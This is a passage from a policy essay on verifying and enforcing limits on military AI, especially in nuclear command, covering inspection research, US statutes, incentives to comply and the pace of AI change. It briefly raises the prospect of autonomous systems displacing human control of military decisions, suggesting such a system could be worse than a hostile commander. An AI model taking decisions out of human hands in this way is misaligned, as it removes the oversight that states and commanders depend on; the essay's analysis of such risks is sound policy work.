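Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to take a leading role in making more of this checkable. Their 2026 position paper, published at a major machine-learning conference, compares AI with two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25. The missiles looked the same from the outside, but a 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No equivalent test exists for AI, and methods for interpreting what happens inside a neural network are not yet good enough to convince experts in general.

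They propose research on tamper-resistant safeguards, on monitoring the computing power used for military AI, and on ways for states to decide which code, data and logs inspectors may see. They suspect that computing power indicates risk better in military AI than in AI generally, but have not tested this. It seems unlikely to hold for nuclear command, where the most dangerous software may be small.

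Even if armed forces deployed today's models, a state could check whether it had received notice of an exercise, so the paper goes too far in claiming that no arms control agreement could then realistically be enforced. But the claim is reasonable for a rule about how a model will behave in a crisis, since nobody can verify that in advance. Fujimoto and Benz also acknowledge that making military AI more transparent looks like an insurmountable political problem at present, and that the Biological Weapons Convention still has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation.

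Even with better tools, researchers could only tell governments how likely a test was to detect a breach. Governments would still have to decide whether that likelihood was high enough. The history of nuclear testing suggests that technical work can usefully begin before governments make that decision. Daley describes an international group of scientific experts that spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He thinks AI would need much shorter cycles of testing and revision.

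### Reasons to comply without inspection

A state may keep to a tier because it fears its own software. Leaders who gave a machine the power to launch nuclear weapons would risk starting a war by accident and losing control of their most important forces. Most governments would therefore probably gain less from secretly breaking the top-tier rule than from complying with it, so the pledge may need little monitoring. A government that expected a surprise attack to kill its leaders might see this differently, as the Soviet Union did when it built Perimeter.

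This fear restrains states less in the middle tiers, where faster software offers a real military benefit. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, wrote in a memo quoted by Basumallik and colleagues that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Fujimoto and Benz expect such competition to gradually push people out of military decisions. They suggest that each state might benefit from insisting that its adversaries keep humans in control, since an autonomous system could be worse than a hostile commander.

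#### What American law requires

Domestic law can support a voluntary pledge by making it harder for a government to abandon quietly. The U.S. Congress's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual defence act, makes it American policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision on using nuclear weapons.

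The provision is weaker than a ban because it is a statement of policy that uses the word "should" and contains no penalty or duty to report. But it usefully covers carrying out the president's decision and confirming that messages from commanders are genuine, which the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi left out. It does not require human action when software assesses a warning.

Congress has considered a stronger rule. A Senate committee approved provisions on AI and autonomous weapons for the 2027 act, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). PolicyRisk, a website that summarises legislation, says the Senate bill would prohibit using AI to decide on a nuclear launch and require rules on testing and human oversight before the Pentagon developed or fielded AI in weapons. The House passed its own version in July 2026, but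 Senate Democrats blocked the Senate bill that month in protest at the war with Iran. Senator Tim Kaine later told Defense Daily that he expected Congress to settle the act alongside defence spending, so the prohibition was still a proposal.

Another provision, already in force, could give the Pentagon something like risk tiers. Basumallik and colleagues report that Section 1533 of the 2026 act requires a Pentagon team to set levels of assessment for AI models according to the risk of their final use. The Pentagon must then assess its major AI systems by January 2028, but a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. A program that a few dozen officers use to interpret missile warnings could fall below that threshold, even though it might be among the Pentagon's most dangerous AI systems.

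How much these laws would reassure a rival depends on whether the president obeys them. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* reports that the Trump administration has refused to follow some congressional directions and claimed that Congress lacks the authority to limit the administration's power. Congress can respond by withholding money, investigating or impeaching, but it cannot enforce the law itself. A statute would still be more reassuring than the 2024 White House framework, because Trump could replace the framework with a memorandum, while repealing a law takes a vote that foreign governments can see. Chinese or Russian legislation would reassure outsiders less, since few would expect courts or legislators to enforce it against the leadership.

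#### Reputation

Reputation restrains a state only if it fears that a violation will be discovered. Insiders can reveal what inspectors and satellites miss. Iraq concealed much of its biological weapons programme until Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. Military AI may be easier to expose in this way, because many of the engineers work for private companies and some may leave or object. The likelihood of such a leak is hard to estimate and probably differs greatly between the United States and North Korea.

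Governments also care about reputation to different degrees, and with different audiences. A British breach could damage relations with allies that share intelligence, whereas Russia has already accepted much greater harm to its reputation from the war in Ukraine. Shoker and colleagues found at their 2023 workshop that it was unclear which incentives would persuade different states to adopt confidence-building measures for AI. Concern for reputation does not provide that incentive for the states that seem least likely to comply.

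### Does AI change too fast for a code?

A state might comply with a code that no longer covers the AI its rivals use. The workshop participants warned that diplomacy often moves more slowly than technology. Fujimoto and Benz likewise write that negotiations can take so long that the most advanced systems change before states reach an agreement.

Perry World House replies that armed forces absorb AI slowly, because they must fit a new tool into their training, doctrine and routines before it gives them much advantage. An agreement reached now would therefore govern capabilities that remained unsettled for years.

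The Pentagon's timetable offers some support for this view. Its team has until June 2027, about a year and a half after Congress ordered the work, to develop a standard way of assessing AI models, while companies release new models many times a year. Nuclear operations may change even more slowly, since they are a low priority in the Pentagon's current plans for AI. But slow assessment does not prove slow adoption, because the armed forces may start using the models before anyone has finished assessing them.

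The Trump administration is trying to shorten the delay. Its June 2026 memorandum gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing procedures so that they could quickly bring in the most advanced models from several suppliers. Large bureaucracies do not always speed up when ordered to, but the order makes past delays a less reliable guide to future ones.

Perry World House's argument is also stronger for installing a system than for updating it. Connecting a language model to a headquarters may take years of security work and training, but replacing it with a newer model could then take days. Officers would have the same screens and procedures, but the advice they received might be quite different.

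Slow adoption reassures a rival only if the rival can see that it is slow. Canfil's account suggests that rivals often cannot. China might assume that an American warning centre already uses a model announced last month, even if the Pentagon will need three more years to install it. Even if the notices and exchanged test procedures revealed no violations, they could correct exaggerated fears about what the other side had already fielded.

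The objection about pace is most serious for rules that name particular models or set technical limits, such as an amount of computing power. It is much weaker against a rule that a person must check a missile warning against a separate source, because that rule would apply equally to software from 2026 and 2036. Testing requirements fall in between, because the duty to test could last for decades but the tests would need regular revision.
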